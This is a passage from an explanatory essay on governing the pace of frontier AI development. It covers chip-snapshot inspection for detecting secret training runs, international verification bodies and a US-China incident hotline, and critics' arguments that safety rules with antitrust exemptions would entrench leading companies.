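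Chips are easier to count than ideas, and frontier training needs a lot of computing power from a few suppliers, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run produced each one. If a secret run used one chip in a hundred, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of its chips. They would also need a register of chip sales, because a sample can't include chips that nobody has declared.

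This method suits a pause in large training runs, which use many thousands of chips for weeks. It is much less useful for a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, because using a new model for research looks the same from outside as using it for anything else. Inspectors would have to see what people asked the model to do. A pause that other countries can check may therefore have to be cruder than the one that would be best for safety.

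The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it relies on each side to report its own failures. Carlsmith mentions inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. He also raises the stranger possibility that countries could deliberately build data centres that would be easy to attack if an agreement broke down. But he worries that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could concentrate power dangerously.

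### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics say all the collective remedies would help companies already at the top. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

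The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the AI debate is public and most people distrust the industry. Publicity helps, but companies could still capture regulators later, when officials write the detailed rules and fewer people are watching.

Amodei's other answer is that the law would apply only to frontier companies. His proposed waiting period would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, so whether this protects newcomers depends on what a new model is compared with. If it is compared with all existing models, the wait holds back the leader while others catch up. If it is compared with the company's own last model, a newcomer making a big jump has to wait as long as the leader and may never close the gap.

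The objection is strongest against a private agreement, because the companies in it would decide who has to slow down and by how much. Felstead wants the law to allow some cooperation on safety but opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He would permit only a narrow arrangement, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.
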